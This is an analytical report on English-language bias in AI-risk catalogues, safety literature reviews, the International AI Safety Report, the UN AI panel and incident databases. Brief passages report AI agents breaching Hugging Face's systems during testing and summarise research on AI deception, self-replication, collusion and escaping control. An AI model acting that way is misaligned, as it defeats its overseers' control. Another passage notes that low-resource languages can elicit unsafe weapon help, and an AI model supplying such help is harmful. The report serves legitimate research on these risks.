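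A deeper problem with the defence is that importance is the wrong test for a catalogue. People are most likely to translate frameworks that are official or widely cited, and widely cited frameworks tend to list risks that others list too. The risks missing from a catalogue are the unusual ones, which could easily appear in an obscure document. The defence would work better for an expert report that tries to describe mainstream opinion.

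Translation can also affect how a risk is classified. The team copies risks verbatim and classifies them by their wording, but the Chinese word *anquan*, like the Portuguese *segurança*, covers both safety and security. The repository has a subdomain for security vulnerabilities and a separate domain for safety failures, so a translator's choice of word could determine a risk's category.

This evidence suggests that the defence holds fairly well for major Chinese institutional frameworks that someone in the repository's network is likely to notice. There is almost no evidence on whether it holds for academic and civil-society frameworks in other languages.

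### What a missing framework could add

The frameworks added later mostly repeat known kinds of risk. The first 43 together cover 23 of the 24 subdomains. The 31 later ones added the last subdomain, multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, for example by colluding. Five of the later documents, including the one from Shanghai, discuss such risks.

The two institutional Chinese frameworks fit the same pattern. TC260's framework covers 15 of the 24 subdomains, well above the median of 8, and the Shanghai framework covers 9, but neither covers a subdomain that no other document does. This suggests that a few more non-English frameworks would mostly add new wordings and examples. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the coders sorted the risks into categories they had developed mainly from frameworks by English-speaking authors, and new kinds of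 risk can still fit into broad categories. The coders also did not assign 219 of the 1,725 risks (13%) to any subdomain, so the database could contain an unfamiliar risk that did not change its categories.

The repository also reports how often frameworks mention each subdomain, and a single missing framework would change those figures only slightly. Multi-agent risks appear in 5 of the 72 documents whose risks the team could classify, or 7%, and Slattery and colleagues conclude that the topic deserves more attention. If the team had missed ten non-English frameworks, adding them would lower the share to 6% (5 of 82) if none mentioned multi-agent risks, or raise it to 18% (15 of 82) if all did. Either way, most documents would not mention the topic. Unfair discrimination, now in 63% of the documents, would end up between 55% and 67%. Ten missing frameworks would therefore not change the conclusions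 about which topics are common and which are rare. Fifty might, and nobody knows whether the number missing is closer to ten or fifty.

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements* illustrates what a new kind of risk might look like. Its appendix lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as text that incites people to subvert state power. The repository has no subdomain for harm to a government's authority. A coder would probably file the item under toxic content, whose definition mentions inflammatory political speech. But another subdomain treats automated censorship as a harm, so blocking some of this content, as the Chinese document requires, might itself count as a harm in the repository. Adding the document would not commit the team to its view, since Slattery and colleagues say that including a risk does not endorse how its authors frame it. It would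 show readers that these frameworks differ on what counts as a harm, which readers cannot learn from a count of subdomains.

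## Systematic reviews of AI safety papers

The MIT AI Risk Repository has a written rule excluding non-English documents. Several of the best-known reviews of AI safety papers have no such rule, but they may not include many more non-English papers than the repository does. Reviewers narrow the literature earlier, when they choose which indexes to search, conferences to read or older surveys to start from.

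### An index search with no language rule

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) surveys mainly peer-reviewed research to see which risks it addresses and what remedies it proposes. It partly responds to the view that AI safety is about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

The reviewers searched Web of Science and Scopus, finishing on 1 November 2023. Their English search string combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with a term for some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then screened titles and abstracts, followed by full texts, and kept 383 papers.

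The review excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give safety as a motivation, or dealt with one narrow application. Language is not among these criteria or the review's listed limitations, which concern the search date, preprints, online forums such as LessWrong, and the reviewers' labelling of the papers.

Vera-Baceta and colleagues found that about 6% of the technology documents in Scopus and 1% of those in Web of Science were not in English. If safety papers are typical of technology documents, roughly 27 to 160 of the 2,666 were in another language. The reviewers may have translated such papers, rejected them or never come across any, and their description of the method doesn't show which. They promised to publish the list of the 383 selected papers, so readers who have it could at least check what languages those are in.

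Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's main finding is that researchers have done a great deal of concrete work on problems in current systems. The largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers in data. Adding more non-English papers probably wouldn't change this finding, since extra papers can't undo evidence that such work exists, and engineering papers from Brazil or Japan would probably add to it. Excluding forums and most preprints is a bigger problem. People who worry about existential risk do much of their writing there, so leaving it out biases the result toward the view that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue for.

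### Which languages researchers test

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, counted languages directly. They studied research on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for research on language technology. They collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety", discarded the 28% that had nothing to do with LLM safety, and recorded which languages the others studied. The last row of this table is calculated from their counts:

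| Papers by language studied | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 6 | 8 | 11 | 26 | 118 |
| Another language, or several languages | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 35 |
| Second row as a share of the total | 14% | 27% | 15% | 24% | 23% |

The gap that Yong and colleagues describe widened in absolute terms, from 5 papers to 83. But the share of papers that look beyond English was 19% in 2020–2022 (6 of 31) and 23% in 2023–2024 (43 of 187), so this research has grown about as fast as English-only research, from a much lower base.

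The counts are based on the language each paper studies, not the language it is written in. A paper on offensive language in Nepali social media counts as non-English research here even though it is written in English, like nearly all papers at the main ACL conferences. The table would hardly change if nobody had ever written a safety paper in Portuguese, and it would be badly wrong to cite the 23% as the share of safety research published in other languages.

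Yong and colleagues chose ACL venues because they believe these have more linguistic diversity than machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. They acknowledge that they may have missed papers at those conferences and papers that have not been peer-reviewed. Their choice also leaves out national meetings, such as the Brazilian symposium where Alves and colleagues presented. Research on the local language is presumably more common at such meetings. The ACL data offer a hint of this, although from a small sample. Of the papers about a single language other than English, 25% (at most a dozen papers) appeared at workshops, compared with 17% of English-only papers.

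Adding regional venues would therefore probably raise the non-English share. Over the five years, 49 of 218 papers (22%) were on languages other than English. Fifty more would raise the share to 37%, and 120 more would match the number on English. Regional venues worldwide could plausibly supply 120, but a wider search would also add papers from the machine learning conferences, so English would probably stay well ahead.

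The choice of languages can also change the result of a safety test. Yong and colleagues reanalysed harmlessness scores that an earlier team had given to four models in ten languages. OpenAI's ChatGPT averaged 85.6 and Google's PaLM-2 averaged 82.2. A cautious buyer might instead compare each model's lowest score in any language. Without Bengali, both models score lowest in Japanese, where ChatGPT leads by 79.0 to 70.1. With Bengali included, ChatGPT's lowest score falls to 62.6 and PaLM-2 leads. Both models are long out of date, but adding one language reversed their ranking. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, by contrast, results in Portuguese closely matched those in English, so a result in one language does not reliably predict the result in another.

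Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, covered a similar topic without restricting the venues. In May 2025 they entered an English query into Google Scholar, which returned about 2,500 papers. They stopped at the tenth page of results, after two pages in a row with nothing relevant. At the usual ten results per page, that is about 100 papers, or 4% of the total. Stopping early saves a lot of time if the relevant papers come first, but Google Scholar ranks papers partly by citation count, so a rarely cited paper from a regional venue is likely to be further down.

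The search found 43 candidates. Another 19 came from an earlier survey of safety datasets by Röttger and colleagues, and 10 came from an AI search tool. Removing duplicates and reading the full texts left 43 papers, whose datasets cover 111 languages. Chinese, French and Italian were the most common after English.

Krasnodębska and colleagues exclude studies of English alone but state no criterion for the language of publication. They also write that they omitted papers on only one language because these resembled the others in method and findings, yet ten of the datasets they analyse cover a single language, so it is unclear how they applied this rule. The rule would exclude much regional research if applied strictly, since a Brazilian team, for example, has most reason to test only Portuguese. Krasnodębska and colleagues think it "highly probable" that they missed valuable datasets, especially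 for languages with few digital resources, and they invite readers to send them more.

### When a list of conferences defines the field

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model instead of a keyword search to find safety papers. The model classified the 69,290 main-track papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Four machine learning conferences supplied 76.5% of the papers, three on language technology 21.1%, and three on AI ethics and society 2.5%. The model identified 2,182 papers as mainly about safety, and the yearly number rose from 34 to 1,282.

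This method doesn't exclude papers for using the wrong keyword, but it includes only papers accepted by prestigious conferences. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their corpus omits workshop papers, journal articles, preprints and industry reports. It also omits papers from national conferences.

Silva and Oduro examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. Of the 2,182 abstracts in their corpus, drawn from ten leading conferences, 8 mention race and none names a Black or African-diaspora community. They acknowledge that this is partly because they class most work on social bias as ethics rather than safety. The corpus can support a claim about what leading conferences publish as safety research, but it is too narrow for their broader conclusion that "AI safety does not address anti-Blackness". A study of racial bias in Portuguese-speaking chatbots, for example, could easily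 have appeared elsewhere.

In their data, the choice of venues also affects some topics far more than others. Leaving out the three ethics conferences would remove only 63 of the corpus's 2,182 safety papers (3%), but 139 of its 254 papers on race (55%). Research on particular countries and languages may be just as concentrated in regional venues. If so, a review could include nearly all AI safety papers and still miss most of the ones about Brazil, though nobody seems to have measured this.

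An English-only rule can have little effect in a review that selects papers by venue. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) covers 100 papers from eight venues, including the CHI conference on human–computer interaction and USENIX Security. It accepts only studies in English, but those venues already publish in English.

### Reviews that start from other reviews

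Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's set are mainly about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or controlling AI systems that might resist oversight. Much of the work on these subjects appears in preprints and company reports, so reviewers have to look for it there.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, assessed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could help an AI system escape human control, such as deceiving people or copying itself to other computers. They took the studies from existing surveys, notably the International AI Safety Report, and from online searches up to August 2025. They prioritized influential studies, required an explicit link to loss of control, and left out most blog posts and studies of a single model. Overall, they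 judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious weaknesses.

A review compiled this way inherits the gaps in its sources. If a survey contains a tenth of the relevant research in Chinese, a review that draws only on that survey can contain at most a tenth. Readers who see the same studies in both may also mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. The online searches could have filled some of the gaps, but Uuk and colleagues do not say in their description of the selection how many of the 19 studies came from those searches.

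Other reviews take a smaller share of their papers from earlier reviews. Röttger and colleagues' survey supplied about a quarter of Krasnodębska and colleagues' candidates (19 of 72, before they removed duplicates). Reviews that follow citations also depend on other authors' choices about what to cite. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which is about structured arguments that a system is safe, reached 807 papers by following citations from nine starting points and found 1,235 by searching four digital libraries.

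Uuk and colleagues reasonably argue that a keyword search would return many irrelevant results and miss many relevant studies. They say the literature on loss of control is small and fast-moving, and consists mostly of preprints and reports that are not indexed under standard terms.

Other reviewers have run into both problems. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews the risks that AI assistants create for people other than their main user. Of its 58 studies, 30 are arXiv preprints, and its authors warn that they may have missed others because research communities use different terms for the same things. Pilot searches for *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) returned too many irrelevant records, so the reviewers required words such as "practitioner" and "interview". They admit that this could exclude relevant studies.

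The defence explains why Uuk and colleagues did not attempt an exhaustive search, but not why they preferred influential studies. That preference would count against a little-cited paper from Recife even if they had found it. The defence also doesn't rule out a few targeted searches in Chinese or Japanese, which would have been much less work.

They concede that selecting for influence probably favours striking positive results, because null results get less attention. But they argue that this makes their conclusion of "weakly plausible" safer, since even a selection tilted towards alarming findings supports nothing stronger. That argument holds if the missing studies are mostly null results, but not if one of them is positive and better designed than the studies they had.

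Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence separately for eight properties of AI systems, and under their rules a single study can change a rating. One sufficiently rigorous positive study is enough to make a property "highly plausible" if no other study provides evidence against it. Their rating for goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training, is based on one study. For autonomous replication, they found one study for and one against, and called the evidence "speculative". Removing the positive study would lower the rating to "weakly implausible", and adding a second could raise it to "weakly plausible". Uuk and colleagues published their rules, so anyone who finds a relevant study in another language can rate it the same way and see whether the result changes.

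### Reviews that accept only English

Several reviews on narrower subjects explicitly include only work in English. *Ethical Concerns of Generative AI and Mitigation Strategies* (2025), which narrowed 5,013 records to 39 papers, considers only English-language studies. So does *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how safety testing of LLMs can fail. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a quick scan of proposed ways to reduce AI risks, also excludes documents in other languages, but lists this as a limitation.

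The rule against papers not written in English looks strangest in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which reviews safety in languages with few digital resources, especially African ones. The review excludes studies that test only English, but a study of Swahili chatbots qualifies only if it is written in English.

Two reviews report how many papers they removed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), which includes 38 studies, rejected three records as "non-English or inaccessible". This category combines two reasons, so anywhere from zero to three records may have been rejected for language.

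*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) excluded 13 papers because they were not available in English. It then considered 172 others and included 85, or about half. If the 13 had been included at the same rate, they would have added six or seven papers, about 7% of the new total. That is a small loss for a review of this size, but the estimate covers only the non-English papers that the search found.

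The table below compares five reviews that state no language rule with seven that have one, including the review of AI safety for young people. The sample is small. The last seven are included because they have a rule, so the table can't show how common such rules are.

| Review | Where the papers came from | Language of publication | Reason given with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Web of Science, Scopus, citations | No rule stated | |
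| Yong and colleagues | ACL conferences and workshops | No rule stated | |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | Google Scholar, an earlier survey, an AI search tool | No rule stated | |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten leading conferences | No rule stated | |
| Uuk and colleagues | Existing surveys, online searches | No rule stated | |
| *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* | ACM, IEEE and USENIX libraries | English only | None |
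| *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* | arXiv, OpenAlex and a third database | English only | None |
| *Toward Safe LLM Agents* | Literature search, 2022–2026 | Rejected "non-English or inaccessible" records | None |
| *EvalSafetyGap* | Literature from 2018 to June 2026 | English only | None |
| *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* | Quick scan without a systematic search | English only | None |
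| *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* | Literature search, reference lists | English only | None |
| *Ethical Concerns of Generative AI and Mitigation Strategies* | Online databases | English only | None |

None of the seven gives a reason alongside its rule, whereas the MIT AI Risk Repository's team at least cited the cost of translation.

The choice of databases may exclude more regional work than the eligibility rules do. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) searched the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, Scopus and Springer "to ensure comprehensive coverage". All but Scopus are run by publishers and mainly hold those publishers' own work. SOL, the Brazilian Computer Society's equivalent library, isn't in any of the database lists described here. A team that dropped its English-only rule but kept its databases would probably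 gain only a few papers.

Reviewers have also begun to use language models to screen papers, which could remove non-English papers even when no rule excludes them. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for reviews that use AI, warns that a model may judge records in other languages less reliably, which could shift a collection towards English without the team noticing. It encourages teams to report the number of papers in each language before and after AI screening. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 screened the records and applied an English-only rule. Those counts would show how many papers in African languages the search had found before the model applied the rule.

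## The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, wanted a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. This led to the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the think tank BISI.

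In his foreword, Bengio calls the International AI Safety Report "the most rigorous assessment of AI capabilities, risks, and risk management available". But its rigour depends on the experts who write and check it, not on a documented search.

### Who writes it and who checks it

Thirty-three people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio. BISI credits over 100 authors, but that figure includes advisers. Two of the 33 list no institution. Among the other 31, the only employer outside Europe and North America appears to be Concordia AI, which follows AI safety work in China.

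Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The team then sends a combined draft to an Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate".

Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominate the members of the advisory panel, according to the abstract of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The countries include Brazil, China, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but not the United States. English is neither an official language nor the main one in 18 of the 29.

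The 24 senior advisers include researchers at universities in Brazil, Chile and China. Other reviewers based in Africa or Asia include the African Centre for Technology Studies, Digital Umuganda in Rwanda, Qhala in Kenya, and Naver in South Korea.

### No stated rule on sources

Bengio and colleagues describe who wrote and reviewed the report, but their account of the process doesn't mention a search strategy, a standard for source quality or a policy on languages. Under the process they describe, contributors could cite a paper in Portuguese but wouldn't have to look for one.

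Uuk and colleagues' argument against an exhaustive keyword search also applies here, because much of the evidence about the newest models is in preprints and company documents. But a team that can't search everything can still state which languages its writers searched in, even if that was only English.

The International AI Safety Report flags one possible source of bias in its reference list. An asterisk marks any work that a for-profit AI company published, or for which more than half of the authors work at such a company. Readers can therefore see when a claim about a product relies on its developer's own account. The list does not mark language, so anyone who wants to know how much of the report relies on English sources has to go through the references.

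### What the references contain

The table below covers the first 173 references, or 12% of the list. They come from the opening chapters, which explain what general-purpose AI is and what it can do. The count relies on each entry's asterisk, title, publisher and link.

| Type of reference | Number out of 173 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Links to arXiv | 85 | 49% |
| Has the industry asterisk | 65 | 38% |
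| Either of these | 110 | 64% |
| Not in English | 1 | 0.6% |
| Probably from a regional venue | 1 | 0.6% |

The only reference not in English is a Chinese product page for a model from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, so the sample contains no research papers in other languages. The regional source is an English article comparing two video-generation tools, in a journal that appears to be published in South Korea. A survey of AI agents in *Science China Information Sciences* could also count as regional, although that journal publishes in English for an international readership.

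These shares may not hold for the whole report. The opening chapters describe AI products, so they cite many technical documents from the companies that make them. The chapters on crime or labour markets could cite more government documents in languages other than English. If the rate did hold, the full list would contain about eight documents that aren't in English (1,451 ÷ 173 ≈ 8.4).

Vera-Baceta and colleagues' language shares for technology documents offer a rough comparison. At those shares, 173 documents picked at random would include about 10 not in English if they came from Scopus, and about 2 if they came from Web of Science. The sample's share of English documents is therefore close to that of Web of Science. The count doesn't show whether this is because the writers missed relevant work in other languages or because researchers who study advanced AI nearly always publish in English.

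The sample has better coverage of non-English languages as a research topic. At least seven of the 173 references examine how AI performs across languages or cultures, though all seven are written in English. One surveys language models for African languages, and another investigates safety problems in multilingual settings.

### What reviewers can add

Teresa Ludermir, one of the senior advisers, works at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Recife, where the invented chatbot study comes from. If that study existed, she might well know its authors, and she could tell the report's writers about it even if no index listed the conference.

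National nominations also ensure some geographic breadth. Most of the documents that the MIT AI Risk Repository added on recommendation came from English-speaking countries, while the International AI Safety Report's nominees come from 29 countries, whether or not the writers already knew them.

But the nominees and most of the other reviewers comment on a finished draft. A reader can easily spot a mistake in a paragraph about cyberattacks, but will notice that it omits a Japanese study only if they know the study and think of it while reading. No single nominee is likely to know a whole country's research on cyberattacks, biological weapons, labour markets and all the other topics in the 220-page report.

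Countries also differ in how many reviewers they have. In *International AI safety report 2026*, Australia's Department of Industry lists a national nominee and four Australian organisations that contributed. Brazil has a nominee and one other contributor, Ludermir. The company reviewers include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or ByteDance, although the report cites documents from all three.

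The writers' affiliations are weak evidence of whether they could read a paper that a reviewer suggested in another language, since someone at a German institute may read Russian or Chinese. Outsiders also can't tell how often reviewers suggest such papers. Unlike the MIT team, Bengio and colleagues don't say in their account of the process how many recommendations they received or accepted, so the reviewers' effect on the sources is unknown.

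### The narrower scope of the 2026 edition

The 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The new one covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues say this narrower scope complements broader assessments, including one by a new UN panel.

The change excludes some regional research regardless of language. Melo and Souza's study of social bias in Portuguese would now be out of scope, but Alves and colleagues' evaluation of a chatbot filter would still qualify because the report covers technical safeguards.

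The narrower focus probably does make evidence from most countries less relevant to what the most advanced models can do. The UN panel cites figures showing that American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025. Most of the evidence about those models comes from their developers and a few specialist testers. Chinese sources are an exception, since China produced 35 of the 107.

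But the 2026 edition has chapters on crime, manipulation, labour markets and human autonomy, subjects on which results can differ by country. The UN panel gives an example from employment research. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers. Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. A reader of only the American study could easily have drawn too general a conclusion. Both studies are in English, so the example illustrates the risk of overlooking a country, but overlooking a study written in Korean could mislead readers in the same way.

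Local-language evidence can also bear on the most severe risks. The UN panel notes that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. Someone seeking help with a weapon could exploit this by asking in one of those languages. Tests of safeguards in Swahili or Quechua are therefore relevant to misuse of the most advanced models, even if nobody trains such models where those languages are spoken.

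A missed source is most likely to undermine the report's claims that evidence is lacking. For example, Bengio and colleagues write that AI is helping criminals with scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited". That may well be true, but if a national police force published yearly counts in its own language, they could have missed them. The report does not document a search, so readers can't tell whether little data exists or little was found.

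So for much of what the 2026 edition covers, the narrower scope makes regional evidence less visible without making it less relevant.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel must publish a yearly synthesis of existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, without recommending policies. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* about the panel, the Secretary-General chose 40 candidates from over 2,600 applicants in more than 140 countries, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members can share a nationality.

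The International AI Safety Report gets most of its geographical breadth from people who comment on drafts, whereas the UN panel's breadth comes from its members, who are the authors. Eight members are from Africa and four are from Latin America and the Caribbean. The membership list gives nationalities, though, and some members work in other countries. For example, Hoda Heidari of Iran is at Carnegie Mellon University, and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal is at Princeton.

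The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July. Its members had three months, during which they met once in person for three days and over 60 times online. They planned to consult outside experts more widely afterwards. Neither the FAQ nor the report's account of this process gives a rule on sources or languages.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
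|---|---|---|
| Writers | 33 people under the chair, nearly all at European or North American institutions | 40 members from all five UN regions |
| Outside review | National nominees, senior advisers, companies, civil society | Wider consultation planned after publication |
| Language rule in the account of the process | None | None |
| References counted | First 173 of 1,451 | All 386 |
| Not in English | 1 (0.6%) | 3 (0.8%) |

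The three references in languages other than English are a French government page about mental health and two Russian company posts announcing language models. None is a research paper, which suggests that a varied group of authors is not enough to bring in research in other languages.

The comparison is an imperfect test because the two reports cover different subjects and the panel worked quickly. Its members might have used more sources in their own languages if they had had more time, but the report might have had no such sources if they had not been on the panel.

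The membership may have had more effect on which places and languages the report discusses. The report describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". It also cites a study of a chatbot for community health workers in Rwanda. Some of this evidence comes from the members' own papers, which are in English. Tuka Alhanai is the first author of a cited paper on improving language models for African languages, and Anna Korhonen co-wrote one on how AI ranks the world's languages.

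Two references are papers from AfricaNLP, a workshop on African languages. They have different authors and titles but link to the same page, so at least one is probably wrong. Even a reviewer who knew the field well could miss such an error if they read only the main text.

The panel recognises the broader problem, writing that evidence on the impacts of AI is "concentrated in high-income, English-language contexts", although it cites no source for this. It may be right, but a reference list that is 99% English is weak support, because the list would look much the same if the members hadn't looked for plentiful evidence in other languages. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel also warned in its press release that governments rely on evidence and perspectives that do not necessarily reflect local realities.

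The UN panel and the safety report are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel. Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the safety report and members of the UN panel, and Balaraman Ravindran is a member of both the UN panel and the safety report's panel. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, is a listed author of the safety report. Three of the UN panel's 386 references are to the safety report or its updates. If neither the panel nor the safety report cites a particular Korean study, a reader shouldn't conclude that two separate groups looked for it and found nothing.

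Their subjects overlap as well. Loss of control is one of the safety report's main topics, and the first of the panel's shorter briefs is also about it, although the panel had suggested the environment and child safety as possible topics. The brief, which the panel announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), covers AI agents that breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents.

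A broad membership has benefits besides finding sources. Tony Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility to keep their authority. Governments may be more willing to accept a finding if experts from their region helped to write it. Translation could also help. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages and the full text in English and French. Translation makes the report easier to read and criticise, but it doesn't make the writers more likely to read research in those languages.

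### Asking for sources before drafting

Both bodies already have people who could point them to work in other languages, but neither describes asking those people for sources before the writing starts. Asking then would avoid the main weakness of reviewing a draft, which is that reviewers have to notice what it leaves out. A nominee from Japan, for example, could list the most important Japanese documents on each topic.

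If each of the safety report's 29 national nominees suggested five documents, the writers would have 145 to consider, equal to a tenth of the current reference list. They could machine-translate the documents and reject most of them. Publishing the suggestions with a reason for each rejection would also show how much relevant work their usual methods miss. The report could mark references that aren't in English with a second symbol, next to the asterisk it uses for industry references.

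The nominees would also overlook some research. They might favour official documents or their colleagues' papers, and one person still can't cover every subject. But this approach would take few resources, and the UN panel could try it soon. Its members serve for three years, and their next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

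## AI incident databases

Incident databases record cases in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian. They rely mainly on the news, whereas most of the reviews and expert reports described so far rely on research papers. The two main databases are AIID, which depends on public submissions, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which collects news articles automatically. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a third, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), which works much like AIID.

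AIID accepts reports in over a hundred languages, and the OECD publishes no language limit for AIM. If these databases overlook incidents outside the English-speaking world, the main cause is probably how they collect reports.

### Six filters between a harm and an entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to appear in a public database. (Co-author Sean McGregor founded AIID.) Its example of an incident unlikely to pass them is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people who live in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to pursue a claim, and no journalist covers the story. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

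| Filter | What has to happen | How the credit case could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone could notice it | Each applicant sees only their own rejection |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | Applicants blame the bank's staff |
| Recording | A record of the harm exists and survives | Nobody compares rejections by postcode |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | No journalist covers the story |
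| Capture | The database picks up the report | The only article is in a language no contributor reads |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The article mentions "scoring" but not AI |

Only the fourth failure comes from the original example, in which the harm never becomes news in any language. The others are plausible additions. The same thing could happen in Ohio, so the example is better evidence that databases miss slow, diffuse harms than that they miss foreign ones.

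Language matters most at the capture filter, but it can also matter at attribution and scope, because people use different words for AI or don't mention it at all. Indonesia's national strategy uses the term *kecerdasan artifisial*, while Desyana and Nasution (2025), who compile Indonesian incidents for the digital-rights group EngageMedia, prefer *akal imitasi* in *Pemantauan Media 2025*. They report that the public's varied terms made keyword searches difficult. Someone searching from abroad with one translated phrase would presumably do worse.

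### Volunteers and software

When Mengesha and colleagues counted, AIID had 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions. Anonymous contributors sent 934 of the submissions, and 123 named contributors sent the other 4,932, an average of 40 each. But Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent one report and a handful had sent hundreds, and that the most prolific were current or former AIID editors. AIID's contents therefore depend heavily on what a small group of people read.

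According to AIID's correspondence with its contributors, most come across an article about an incident and submit it, rather than searching for incidents. Some set up keyword alerts, and some use language models or Google Translate to follow news in other languages.

AIM has no such bottleneck. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the articles come from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the groups that Event Registry has tagged with concepts such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition". OpenAI models then sort them into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated events. Of about 1,000 AI-related events a day, the models keep somewhere between 10 and 30. (The OECD gives both figures.)

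Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in AIM, made up of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. AIM has ten times as many entries as AIID, but many are duplicates or general stories about a trend. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so a follow-up published a month later is likely to become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 77 matching entries in AIM, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories. AIID had 12 matches, of which six were individual cases.

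The models also label some odd cases as incidents. The OECD's *AIM* list for May 2026 includes a Brazilian company that used AI to warn motorcyclists about risky riding. Accidents fell, and AIM labels this an "AI incident" because the system affected people's safety. A country's AIM total is therefore a poor measure of how many harms the monitor has found there.

### Which languages each database takes in

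The OECD's current description of AIM's method refers to over 150,000 articles a day but names no languages. Part of the OECD's *Event Registry data* page gives the same number for English articles, which suggests that AIM covered only English under the method that part describes, used before November 2024.

AIM includes sources in languages other than English. The OECD's entry *Indonesian Police Arrest Fraudster Using AI Deepfake to Impersonate Officials* (2025) lists more than 40 articles in Indonesian from outlets such as Kompas, Tempo and detikcom. The wider list also looks international. Ten of the 17 entries at the top of the list on 22 May 2026 were about Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia, South Korea, Spain, Turkey or Ukraine. One reported that the South Korean city of Yangju would get an AI system for traffic safety, a story few foreign newspapers would have covered.

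AIM's coverage may vary by language. Event Registry might process thousands of Indonesian articles a day and only a few in Amharic, or its AI tags might work better in some languages than in others. The OECD could clarify this by publishing how many articles it receives and keeps in each language.

AIID's policy is better documented. All its reports were in English until August 2022, when *Multilingual Incident Reporting* (McGregor and Varela, 2022) announced that the database would accept them in 133 languages. Software would translate each report into the website's languages, English and Spanish, with French due within a month. McGregor and Varela had tested translation between English and Spanish and found the results understandable but awkward. They were wary of adding languages in which no collaborator could correct mistakes.

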